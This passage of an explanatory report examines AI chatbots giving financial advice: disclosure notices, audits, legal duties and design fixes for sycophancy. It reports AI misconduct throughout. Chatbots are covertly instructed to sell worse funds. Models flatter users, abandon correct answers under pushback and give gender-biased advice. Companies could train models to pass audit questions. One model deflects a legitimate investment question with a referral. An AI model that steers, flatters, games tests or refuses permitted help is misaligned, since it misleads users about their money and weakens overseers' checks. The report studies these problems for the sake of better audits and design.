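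This result fits Cain and Banker's argument that disclosure works when it leaves no doubt about the advisor's intentions. They consider that unrealistic for human advisors, whose bias is often unintentional. A chatbot's instructions, however, are text that a company could show to users. This disclosure would not reveal a preference the model picked up in training, and it would work only if the company showed the real instructions.

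Besides their wording, the experiments differ in whether people had an opinion before the chat. People who had already rated a policy could fall back on that opinion when they became suspicious, unlike people choosing between two unfamiliar funds or among books they had just seen for the first time. A similar notice may therefore help a client more when her advisor urges her to sell a fund she already owns than when she is choosing her first fund.

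The outcome in the policy experiment was also an opinion on a scale. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is meant to change her mind may report a smaller change because she doesn't want to seem gullible. The book and fund experiments recorded choices that participants believed would determine what they received. Nobody has yet tested the full notice in a task with choices like these.

The chatbot in the policy experiment could not adapt to the notice either, because the researchers hid from it which participants had seen one. Human advisors exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict, and some of the chatbots in the book experiment tried to use the sponsorship to their advantage. A company that depended on its chatbot's sales would have a strong reason to look for arguments that still worked after the notice. In practice, a similar notice may therefore reduce the effect by less than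 half.

A notice that reduces the influence of all of a chatbot's advice, good or bad, would not improve calibration. Suppose the full notice halved the chatbot's influence in the fund experiment, whichever fund it promoted. The 24-point gain when the chatbot promoted the better fund would shrink to 12 points, and the 29-point loss when it promoted the worse fund would shrink to about 15.

A more useful notice would help clients decide which recommendations to doubt. A client who knows that the bank earns more from provider A has good reason to check a recommendation of A, and can be more confident in a recommendation of B because it goes against the bank's interest. This works only if the chatbot sometimes recommends the less profitable option, which none of the chatbots in the fund experiment was allowed to do. The notice must also name the profitable fund, which the bank notice did not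 do.

### Disclosure and rapport

None of these AI experiments varied how warm the chatbot was. Greubel and colleagues told the chatbot to be friendly in every group, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told theirs to rely on evidence instead of emotional appeals. The results show how far disclosure can limit a persuasive advisor, but they are not evidence that rapport makes disclosure less effective.

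Some results hint at how disclosure and rapport might interact. The full notice made people rate the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, so knowing an advisor's purpose can reduce how much people like it as well as its influence. In the book experiment, participants liked the chatbots better than the search page. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, significantly fewer chatbot users kept their book, even when the chatbot had described every book neutrally. The drop among search users was not significant. Salvi and colleagues suggest that conversation builds trust that is easily damaged once people learn about a commercial motive.

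But the experiments on human advisors also suggest that some clients would rather take doubtful advice than appear to accuse the advisor of bias. This reluctance is probably stronger when the client likes the advisor. People who have talked to a friendly AI every day for a month, as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, may come to feel a similar reluctance. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also expect that a notice may lose its effect as users get used to it. Users can grow more attached over the same weeks, so a notice could have the least effect on those who feel closest to their advisor.

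## Can audits and legal duties replace the client's own judgment?

Disclosure leaves the client to work out how far to discount the advice, whereas an audit has someone else check it. Audits of human advisors have exposed faults that satisfied clients missed. AI advisors are much easier to audit because an auditor can ask the same question a thousand times without training testers or booking appointments.

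The basic method is to collect questions from real users, run each one repeatedly and grade the answers against a standard fixed in advance. It matters who writes the questions, because an expert would include details that most clients leave out, and so would get better answers than they do. According to Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, a typical user might ask where to invest $50 now and $25 a month afterward, without mentioning age, income or debts.

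### Simulating a lifetime of advice

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to an AI advisor: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. After removing messages that were too vague or looked AI-written, they had 952 sets. They then simulated 1,000 people from the age of 22, all of whom followed the AI's advice every year. Each simulated year had four steps:

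1. The program gave the simulated person the messages of a respondent with a similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures in them with the simulated person's own.
2. GPT-5.2 answered in 200 words or fewer.
3. A smaller model converted the answer into dollar amounts to spend and to put into each type of investment.
4. Random events, such as a job loss or a fall in share prices, determined the person's finances for the next year.

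One simulated 26-year-old, for example, earned $68,810 and had $24,380 saved. The message came from someone who wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund, automatic investments and a separate account for fun. The smaller model converted this advice into saving $17,845 that year.

The standard was life cycle theory, the economics of how people should spread their spending and investment risk over a lifetime. Its broad advice is to build a cushion of savings, own diversified stock funds and hold a smaller share of stocks later in life. GPT-5.2 did well on all three. A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000. Nearly all the simulated people came to own stock funds, and virtually all had more than $10,000 by age 30. Two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, gave similar advice.

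The model brought up readily available cash, usually as an emergency fund, in 84% of its answers, although only 6% of respondents had mentioned it. This is fairly strong evidence that it wasn't just endorsing people's existing habits. But the comparison with real people makes the advice look better than it would be in practice, since few of them would follow it perfectly for forty years. When the researchers applied a single year's advice to the respondents' actual finances, stock ownership rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

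The advice was weaker on finer points. When simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, the model recommended cutting their spending by about half, even if they had savings for this situation. It also rarely recommended rebalancing a portfolio after prices had moved. More than 98% of the retirement withdrawals it recommended were 4% of the person's assets or less, while almost nobody in the theoretical benchmark withdrew so little.

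### The same answer can pass one audit and fail another

University of Georgia researchers gave three cases to seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek (Peat, 2026, *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*). All seven recommended withdrawing 4% a year in retirement. The researchers counted this as sound because it matches traditional planning advice, whereas Choukhmane and colleagues counted much the same habit as a fault. Both positions are defensible, because the 4% rule protects retirees who live a long time or meet bad markets but leaves many others with money they could have enjoyed. Auditors therefore need to publish their standards along with their grades. The chatbots' agreement is also weak evidence that they are right, since they probably learned the rule from the same kinds of books and websites.

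The chatbots disagreed more about emergency savings. Claude recommended $37,500 throughout, about $10,000 more than the others' average. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger funds for women and African Americans than for men and white people in the same situation. Meta AI suggested fewer stocks for women. The researchers still thought the advice was sound overall.

Some of these differences could be due to chance if the researchers entered each question only once. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 the same messages five times, the recommended share of stocks had a typical standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. With that much variation, an auditor would need about 165 answers for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points, even if everyone in a group asked the same question. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) used a design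 better suited to this problem. Three models each chose portfolios for the same 1,000 invented investors, whose characteristics varied systematically, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each characteristic from many answers.

### Who ends up with less money

Choukhmane and colleagues also ran the simulation separately with messages from different groups. Average wealth at age 60 was $46,000 (4.1%) lower with messages from people who had answered at least one of five financial literacy questions incorrectly. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) puts the difference at nearly $50,000. Blumberg's *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (2026) attributes it partly to these users saying less about their situation and receiving less personalized advice.

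Being poorer at 60 doesn't prove that the advice was worse. The gap arose because the model recommended that this group put 1.64 percentage points less in stocks, even though it also recommended that they save slightly more. Someone who would panic and sell in a crash may be better off with fewer stocks, just as the money manager's nervous client may have been better off with a smaller fund. But a client who knows little about investing is less likely to mention facts that would justify a different recommendation, or to notice that the advisor never asked for them.

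The evidence on gender is cleaner because the researchers could change only that detail in a message. Adding "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man" lowered the share the model recommended for diversified stock funds by about half a percentage point in a single year. Differences in what men and women wrote lowered it by about another percentage point. A client who sees only her own answer cannot detect either effect.

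### What these audits miss

In the simulation, every request started a new conversation with no memory of the year before. An actual advisor might have talked to the client for months. Most of the sycophancy that Pulipaka and colleagues found came after the first reply, so an audit that stops there could miss it. ChatGPT's finance feature also remembers users' goals and obligations. Those memories could improve its advice or lead it to tell users what they want to hear, and a test with a blank account would not show either effect.

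The respondents wrote their messages for a survey, when they had no particular reason to be upset. Someone who has just lost her job may write differently. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a warm manner did more harm when users were sad, so calm test questions could understate that harm.

A hidden commercial instruction would be harder to catch. An auditor who tested the model from the two-fund experiment without its sales instructions would have given it almost full marks. Auditors therefore have to test the product clients use, through ordinary accounts, as well as the underlying model.

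Auditors can also look for signs of steering in the answers. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 named Vanguard products in 7% of its answers and iShares products in 3.4%, though fewer than 3% of respondents had named any specific product. Recommending a low-cost index fund is reasonable, and there is no evidence that anyone paid for these mentions. But de Silva told Blumberg that AI companies may have an incentive to get people to buy certain products. If a regulator recorded how often each product appeared, it would at least have a reason to ask questions when mentions rose suddenly after a commercial deal.

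Finally, a model update can make an audit out of date overnight. OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update faster than anyone could have designed, run and published a full audit. A small set of daily tests could catch a change like that. The auditor would need to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, or a company could train its model to do well on them.

### An audit that varies rapport

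An audit of rapport has to measure both how often the advice is wrong and how often people follow it when it is. Suppose 10% of a cool advisor's recommendations are wrong and clients follow half of those. For a warm version of the same advisor, 15% are wrong and clients follow 60% of them. (These numbers are invented.) Clients of the cool advisor act on 5 wrong recommendations in every hundred, and clients of the warm one act on 9. The four extra mistakes break down like this:

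- The advice is wrong more often: 5% × 50% = 2.5
- Clients follow more of the wrong advice: 10% × 10% = 1
- Both changes together: 5% × 10% = 0.5

An audit that only grades the advice would find the 2.5, and an experiment that gives everyone the same advice would find the 1, but neither would find all four.

The audit could begin by having a simulated client ask cool, ordinary and warm versions of the advisor for help. Her finances would stay the same, but in some conversations she would be upset, have a long history with the advisor or keep pushing for a bad idea. Some questions should include a dominated option, such as the more expensive of two otherwise identical funds, so that nobody can dispute which answer is wrong.

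Real people would then use the same versions for several weeks to make decisions with their own money. If each person received one piece of wrong advice, the auditor would need nearly 400 people per version to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who follow it. A control group without an advisor would show whether clients would have done better on their own.

Counting the good advice that people follow is just as important. If clients follow 70% of the cool advisor's correct advice and 80% of the warm one's, they act on 63 correct recommendations out of every hundred the cool advisor makes and 68 out of every hundred the warm one makes. Warmth would then have caused five more good decisions as well as four more bad ones. Whether the good decisions outweigh the bad ones depends on what was at stake in each.

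### Good advice that clients did not use

Publishing the results would help only if clients acted on them. In *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (2012), Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues studied a large German brokerage's offer of free advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen customers. The advice came from software with no stake in any product. Following it would have reduced the average share of German stocks in customers' portfolios from 52% to 31%, spreading their risk better.

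Only about 5% accepted. They tended to be wealthier and more financially sophisticated than the other customers, and those whose investments had done worst were less likely to accept. *Good Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2011), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, adds that most of those who accepted ignored the recommendations entirely. More than a third traded against them, buying securities the software had not recommended or selling ones it had told them to keep.

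Following the advice took a lot of work because it meant replacing about three quarters of the average portfolio. Customers also had no easy way to verify that the offer was unbiased, and a phone call from a broker about free advice sounds much like a sales pitch. Their distrust was as badly calibrated as the trust of the Australian clients who praised poor retirement plans. The researchers suggest that future advisors try to build more trust. An honest advisor may therefore need some rapport before clients will use its advice.

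AI companies have less trouble getting people to ask for advice, but a ranking of chatbots could fail the same way the brokerage's offer did, because the people most likely to read it and switch are probably those who need it least. Audit results may be more useful to a bank choosing a model for its assistant, or to a regulator that can order a company to fix one.

### When does a chatbot legally count as an advisor?

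A regulator can only order this if the law covers the advice. The main tests for investment advice come from the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 in the US, the Regulated Activities Order of 2001 in the UK and the MiFID II directive of 2014 in the EU:

| | What counts as regulated advice | What the advisor then owes the client |
|---|---|---|
| US | Advising others about securities, as a business and for compensation | A fiduciary duty, meaning care and loyalty: advice in the client's best interest, with conflicts removed or fully disclosed |
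| UK | Advising an investor, as a business, on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment | Suitable recommendations, and action to deliver good outcomes for retail customers |
| EU | A firm's personal recommendation about a transaction in a financial instrument | Suitable recommendations based on the client's knowledge, finances and goals, in the client's best interests |

US brokers who recommend investments come under a separate rule, Regulation Best Interest, which forbids them to put their own interests ahead of a retail customer's.

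Using software doesn't release a regulated firm from these duties. EU rules explicitly make the firm fully responsible for the suitability of automated advice. If a bank's AI assistant recommended a fund to a customer, the bank would have much the same obligations as if an employee had done it. But the suitability tests cover only investments. They don't apply to help with a budget or a quarrel, and loans and credit cards come under different rules.

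General chatbots are a harder case. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court decided that the publisher of an impersonal investment newsletter did not have to register as an advisor, but a chatbot that reads a user's account balances and then recommends a fund is much more personal. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment advisors, has not settled whether the developer of such a chatbot must register. The law firm Cadwalader quotes Brian Daly, the director of the SEC's investment management division, listing this among the questions regulators may face. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Foster and Sherman (2026), asked the SEC when an AI agent or its developer would have to register, and whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses someone else's AI agent on the broker's platform. *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (The Professions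 Cloud, 2026) reports that in October the division's director told advisors not to wait for guidance on AI.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) holds that users of general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. Fatchett (2026), a lawyer, argues in the opinion piece *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that this position deserves serious scrutiny, while accepting that there are legal complications. The British test depends on whether the advice concerns a particular investment. Telling a client to buy "a global index fund" probably doesn't count, but naming a Vanguard fund and explaining why the client should buy it comes much closer.

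In July 2026, a review led by Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, recommended examining whether financial regulation should cover tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini (The News International, *UK regulator may bring ChatGPT, Claude under its rules*, 2026). More than a quarter of UK consumers trust AI for financial advice, although it has none of the protections of regulated advice (PYMNTS, *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice*, 2026). But in October, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, told Professional Adviser that the regulator would not push for new legislation (*FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). That same week, the FCA urged AI companies to make the limits of their chatbots' guidance clearer (EconoTimes, *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*, 2026). This approach again relies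 on users to read a notice and discount the advice correctly.

In the EU, a recommendation based on a user's own income and goals appears to count as personal under the directive's wording. A developer could still argue that it provides a general tool, not an investment service.

The EU's AI Act applies whether or not the advice is regulated. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. It doesn't require them to reveal a commission. In the policy experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, an AI label made no important difference to the chatbot's influence, so the AI disclosure rule alone will probably do little to help clients match their trust to the advisor's competence.

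Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A bank that ran the chatbot from the two-fund experiment as a real product would have trouble denying that it had deceived its customers, because the chatbot hid its purpose and changed many of their choices. The bank could more plausibly deny that the harm was significant, because the loss from a slightly higher fee builds up slowly, and it isn't clear how a court would treat such a loss. A friendly manner alone would not break the rule, nor would an honest mistake.

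### Should AI companies owe their users loyalty?

Some legal scholars would base the duty on the relationship instead of the type of advice. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued that many online companies resemble doctors and lawyers because their users have to trust them with sensitive information and can't easily check what they do with it. He argued that companies that invite this trust should owe users a fiduciary duty not to use the information against them. In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017), he extended the idea to companies that operate robots and AI agents. The proposed duties are narrower than a doctor's, and companies could still make money from their users.

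The argument fits AI advisors better than the social networks that prompted much of the debate. A chatbot gives personal advice, can build rapport with a client, and may retain what she said about her debts or her marriage. A duty of loyalty would forbid a company from using that knowledge to sell her a worse fund. It would also cover advice about budgets and quarrels, which securities law leaves out. A duty of care could go further and require a company to test a model for sycophancy before releasing it, which OpenAI did not do before the GPT-4o update.

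Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known case against Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argue that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, who may profit when users are worse off. They doubt that a company that depends on advertising could be meaningfully loyal to its users, and they fear that a vague duty would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as limits on the business model. Balkin has replied that directors' duties to shareholders don't excuse a company from obeying the law, including a law that protects users. That answers the formal conflict, but a company would still have a financial reason to read its duty to users as narrowly as possible.

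It is also hard to say what loyalty requires when the client and the expert disagree. If she wants encouragement for a risky business plan, a loyal advisor might respect her choice or try to talk her out of it. Researchers don't even agree on whether the 4% rule is good advice. Courts judge human advisors by asking whether their advice was reasonable, but they look at one client's file at a time. A chatbot gives millions of answers that vary from one run to the next, so a court might instead have to judge how it was tested.

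Liability could also make companies too cautious. In the Georgia test, Gemini answered the investment question by recommending a financial professional instead of a portfolio. This is safe for Google but of little use to someone who can't afford a professional. The advice Choukhmane and colleagues simulated was better than what many people do on their own, and a law that replaced it with referrals could leave poorer clients without any advice.

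A duty of loyalty would not correct honest errors. The Canadian advisors who bought the same expensive funds as their clients were, in a sense, loyal. If a model recommends fewer stocks to women because of patterns in its training data, that serves no one's financial interest, so only a duty of care would cover the error, and only if an audit had found the pattern.

A narrower rule would avoid several of these problems. Lawmakers could forbid companies from instructing or training a chatbot to favor products that pay the company over products that are better for the user. They would not have to define the user's best interest in general, and the chatbot could still give ordinary advice. An auditor with access to the instructions could check them for explicit orders, and could test for trained preferences by asking the model to choose between funds that differ only in cost and in who profits.

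## Which design choices keep trust in line with accuracy?

A legal duty would give an AI company a reason to improve its chatbot, but the company would still have to decide what to change. The table lists six options and the harm from rapport that each could reduce.

| Measure | Harm it could reduce | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Training against sycophancy | Worse advice | A less agreeable advisor, which may also resist valid corrections |
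| Stating uncertainty | Undeserved trust, too little checking | Less reassurance, and some good advice ignored |
| Asking for the user's answer first | Undeserved trust | Effort, and having to form an opinion |
| Prompts to check | Too little checking | Time, and sometimes a fee |
| Showing the advisor's goal and use of personal data | Undeserved trust | More to read |
| Reporting past accuracy | Undeserved trust | Less caution about an accurate advisor's rare mistakes |

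Most trials of these measures did not vary the advisor's warmth, so they show whether a measure helps people handle wrong advice, but not whether it still works on someone who has grown fond of the advisor.

### Training a kind model to disagree

A developer can score an answer's tone and its honesty separately in training, so a sympathetic answer loses points only if it endorses something false. But a client who disagrees is sometimes right. A good advisor should keep its answer if she merely asks "Are you sure?" but reconsider if she mentions that her employer matches her pension contributions.

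Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested whether four small models could learn to resist pressure while still responding to evidence. They measured how often each model dropped a correct answer when a user simply objected, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after reading a relevant reference note. On one fact-checking test, training Llama 3.1 only to resist pressure made it drop correct answers 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers 53.7 points less often. The training had mostly made it less likely to change its answers at all. Training on examples of both resisting pressure and accepting evidence worked much better on that test, where the model gave in 26.4 points less often and still corrected itself about as often as before. But across all four models and four tests, the combined training failed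 to improve both abilities together in 7 of 16 cases.

Even before this training, all four models were less likely to correct themselves when the user framed the same note as her own view. For Llama 3.1, the average correction rate fell from 61% to 54%. This is a flaw in an advisor, because a client is often the only source of information about her own circumstances.

Large developers can train on much more realistic examples. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated grader to check for sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of all these conversations and 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back, compared with 9% when they didn't. Anthropic then created practice conversations that imitated this pushback. The model wrote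 two answers to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's guidelines.

To test the result, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. It was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and less often on other subjects too. Anthropic can't say how much the new training contributed, because the two models also differed in many other ways. In addition, a version of Claude did the grading.

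Users may not like a design change that makes an advisor more accurate. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary GPT-5.4 mini with a frank version instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. After a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the frank version still gave the right answer 81.9% of the time, and the ordinary version did so 59.6% of the time. When nobody argued, the two versions scored about the same on a test of general knowledge.

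Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss policies such as a four-day workweek with one version of the model. On five-point scales, the frank version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. The frank version's instructions may have changed its tone as well as how often it disagreed, so a warmer frank model might lose less approval. Two versions instructed to be sycophantic did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one. Making a model franker may therefore lower users' approval, but making it more flattering would do little to raise it.

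Some of the loss may be temporary. Conlon and Schwardmann think their results are consistent with users discounting a chatbot's advice to allow for its usual flattery, but still reacting when the amount of flattery changes. Users who keep discounting a model's advice after it has stopped flattering them will give that advice too little weight until they notice the change.

### Stating uncertainty

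Chatbots already carry general warnings that they can make mistakes. A warning about a specific answer could be more useful, because it could lower trust in that answer without lowering trust in the others.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer. Four of the answers were wrong. Some people saw only the answers, while others also saw how uncertain the AI was about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or each word. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

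| What the AI showed | Correct answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 0.31 |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 0.22 |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 0.30 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 89% | 57% | 0.31 |

None of the three displays improved calibration or the accuracy of people's final answers. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often overall. People who saw a score for each step searched the web for 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those who saw no uncertainty information, perhaps because seeing the detailed scores felt like checking the answer. The lower calibration score in the second row could be due to chance.

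These displays can only be as good as the confidence scores behind them, and LLMs are often confident when they are wrong. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot marks 40% of its wrong answers and 30% of its correct ones as uncertain. Users who follow all the unmarked answers and none of the marked ones will follow 70% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones, for a calibration score of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. If the chatbot instead marked 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones, their calibration score would be 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Developers should therefore measure how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones before testing how to display them.

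Words may convey uncertainty better than numbers, depending on the phrasing. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

### Why less reliance is not calibration

A measure can reduce overreliance just by making people ignore more advice, including good advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a randomized experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions or estimated quantities from images. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but generally didn't make people better at choosing when to rely on the advice. In some groups, people became more confident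 after choosing badly.

Suppose users follow 80% of correct advice and 50% of wrong advice, and a warning lowers both figures by 20 percentage points. The calibration score stays at 0.3. If the advisor is right 90% of the time, then for every 100 recommendations, the warning prevents 2 mistakes and makes users reject 18 more correct recommendations. If the advisor is right 60% of the time, it prevents 8 mistakes and makes users reject 12 more correct recommendations.

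When every piece of advice matters equally, a warning like this helps overall only if the advisor is wrong more than half the time, because it leads people to reject good advice as well as bad. A chatbot instructed to sell an unsuitable fund could be wrong that often. The warning could also be worth the loss of some good advice if wrong advice would be disastrous, as with a drug dose. For an ordinary budgeting question, it would probably do more harm than good.

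### Answering before seeing the advice

A user who writes down her own answer before seeing the advice has something to compare it with. Research suggests that measures like this, which make people stop and think, can reduce overreliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that these measures take effort, and *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that people tend to rate them less favorably.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice seems to protect mainly people who are sure of themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 cases in which one of 27 participants gave an answer and then saw an AI disagree. Participants switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had been least confident and 36% of the time when they had been most confident. Everyone answered first, so the analysis can't show how much difference answering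 first made. Participants in the puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues also answered first, and those who were unsure still followed most of the wrong advice. Confidence was a poor guide to knowledge in those experiments, so an early answer can also make someone hold on to a mistake.

Answering before seeing the advice may also help users judge the advisor. Jones and colleagues cite work by Pescetelli and Yeung, who found that people without feedback seem to trust advisors who confidently agree with them. Such agreement is a reasonable test when the user is usually right and the advisor forms its opinion independently. The test fails if the chatbot can see the user's answer, because a sycophantic model may agree with whatever the user wrote. An app that asks for the user's answer first should hide it from the model until the model has given its own.

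### Prompts to check

A link to a source makes checking easier, but most people don't follow it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which explanations and links helped reduce overreliance, although few people inspected the evidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research in which citations raised trust even when the sources gave weak support. An unopened link can therefore act as another sign of competence, like a financial planner's professional style. A prompt that names a specific fact to look up, such as a fund's total yearly fee, should be harder to mistake for proof.

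Suggesting a second opinion has different problems. Another chatbot is free, but it may repeat the same mistake if it learned from similar sources. A professional costs money, and some people told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't afford or get access to one. Friends and family may know less about pensions, though they often know the user better.

Sycophantic AI may make people less inclined to ask their friends for advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal questions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks or had no AI. People usually preferred advice from those close to them, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The difference was associated with feeling understood, not with becoming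 more certain. A prompt to ask a friend could help, but people who feel well understood by the chatbot may be the most likely to ignore it.

### Showing goals, data and past accuracy

Rahman and colleagues suggest showing users an AI's goal and how it uses their personal information, and letting them control the personalization, but they have not tested these ideas. Disclosing the goal looks promising, because an explicit notice of persuasive intent roughly halved a chatbot's influence in the policy experiment. Disclosing the use of personal data looks less promising, because tailoring changed participants' rankings in the stock-ranking experiment even though they noticed it. Rahman and colleagues also cite research in which personalized messages outperformed generic ones even when people knew about the personalization.

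A switch that turns off tailored arguments might protect users better than a notice. It would have to let the advisor keep using the facts that good advice depends on. A client's age and debts should affect which fund an advisor recommends, but her love of travel shouldn't affect how hard the advisor sells it.

Telling users how often an advisor has been right on similar questions would address misplaced trust most directly. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) notes that information about a system's accuracy can make people rely on it more, so a single overall figure could add to misplaced trust. Suppose a chatbot is right 9 times in 10 about budgets and 6 times in 10 about pensions. If it answers the same number of questions on each topic, its overall accuracy is 75%, which makes its pension advice look better than it is.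 With separate figures, a user could follow the budget advice and take her pension questions elsewhere.

Accuracy figures for pension advice can't come from users, who seldom learn whether the advice was right. They would have to come from audits that use questions with known answers. In the puzzle experiments, people who had seen an advisor proved right four times were more likely to follow it when it was wrong, so even an accurate record should include examples of what the advisor gets wrong.

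### Should advisors be less warm?

A cooler manner would be easy to introduce, but the evidence that it protects people is mixed. Models that Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned to be cold made fewer errors than warm ones, and people in one quiz accepted more wrong answers from a warm chatbot. In other experiments, a friendlier style had no detectable effect on decisions. People also often accept wrong advice from advisors with no added warmth. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, they accepted about half of the wrong medical answers.

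Anxious users would probably lose the most. Someone ashamed of her debts may stop describing them to an advisor that sounds cold, and its advice would get worse without that information. Others might keep their savings in the bank or switch to a friendlier chatbot that agrees with everything. No experiment has measured these losses for AI advice, but psychotherapy patients who have a better relationship with their therapist tend to have better results. Most customers of the German brokerage also turned down good advice from a source they had no reason to trust.

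Designers would do better to remove habits that make users feel close to a chatbot without helping them. Praise such as "Amazing question!" doesn't help someone choose a pension, and neither does a chatbot's claim to have had human experiences. But recognizing that a user is frightened can help her take in bad news. Pulipaka and colleagues found that instructing four models to be both honest and warm avoided most of the loss of sympathy that came with asking for accuracy alone.

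### What developers say they do

OpenAI publishes its intentions for its models in its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the 2025 version made "warm, empathetic, and helpful" the default style. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Don't be sycophantic" and "Express uncertainty" among its rules. OpenAI still released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, so a written rule against sycophancy doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

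OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the spec in October 2026. Under it, models should stay faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest, support human agency and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, and supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

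In its new Model Spec, OpenAI criticizes models that optimize for "immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). For example, a user might later regret sending an angry email, so the model can raise that possibility but should leave the decision to her. OpenAI also removed much of its style guidance, including language about kindness. Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake, because kindness is more than a style. He says OpenAI also asks models to use personal context silently or naturally where possible. This may make conversations smoother but conflicts with the proposal to show users how an AI uses their data.

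OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to a Reuters report summarized in 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). The company does check its models against the Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests for this that predates the October revision.

Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants Claude to have. According to the document, Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic" and should not encourage reliance that isn't in a person's interest. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while caring that the person has other support too. Amanda Askell of Anthropic told Axios, in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), that telling someone something hard to hear, without being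 harsh, can be a way of caring for them.

Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that the constitution also asks Claude to be calibrated, which means being as confident as its accuracy justifies. Users can learn from what a model says about its own uncertainty only if it is calibrated, but calibration doesn't ensure that they will respond correctly.

### Why satisfaction scores can't show what works

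Suppose a developer changes a financial chatbot and its average rating rises from 4.2 to 4.4. The advice may have improved, or the chatbot may have started agreeing with users more. Dissatisfied users may also have left and stopped giving ratings. If users can't judge the advice, surveying more of them would measure the average more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

A lower rating is just as hard to interpret. Naveed and Fain also had 198 people improve two emails with feedback from the same versions of the model. Another AI graded the final emails and found no significant difference in quality between the model versions. A developer who looked only at the satisfaction scores from the policy discussions would have judged the frank version clearly worse, although it was much better at keeping to the truth under pressure.

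Counting sycophantic replies is an improvement, but it measures only what the model writes. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed a user's mind or whom the user would have asked instead.

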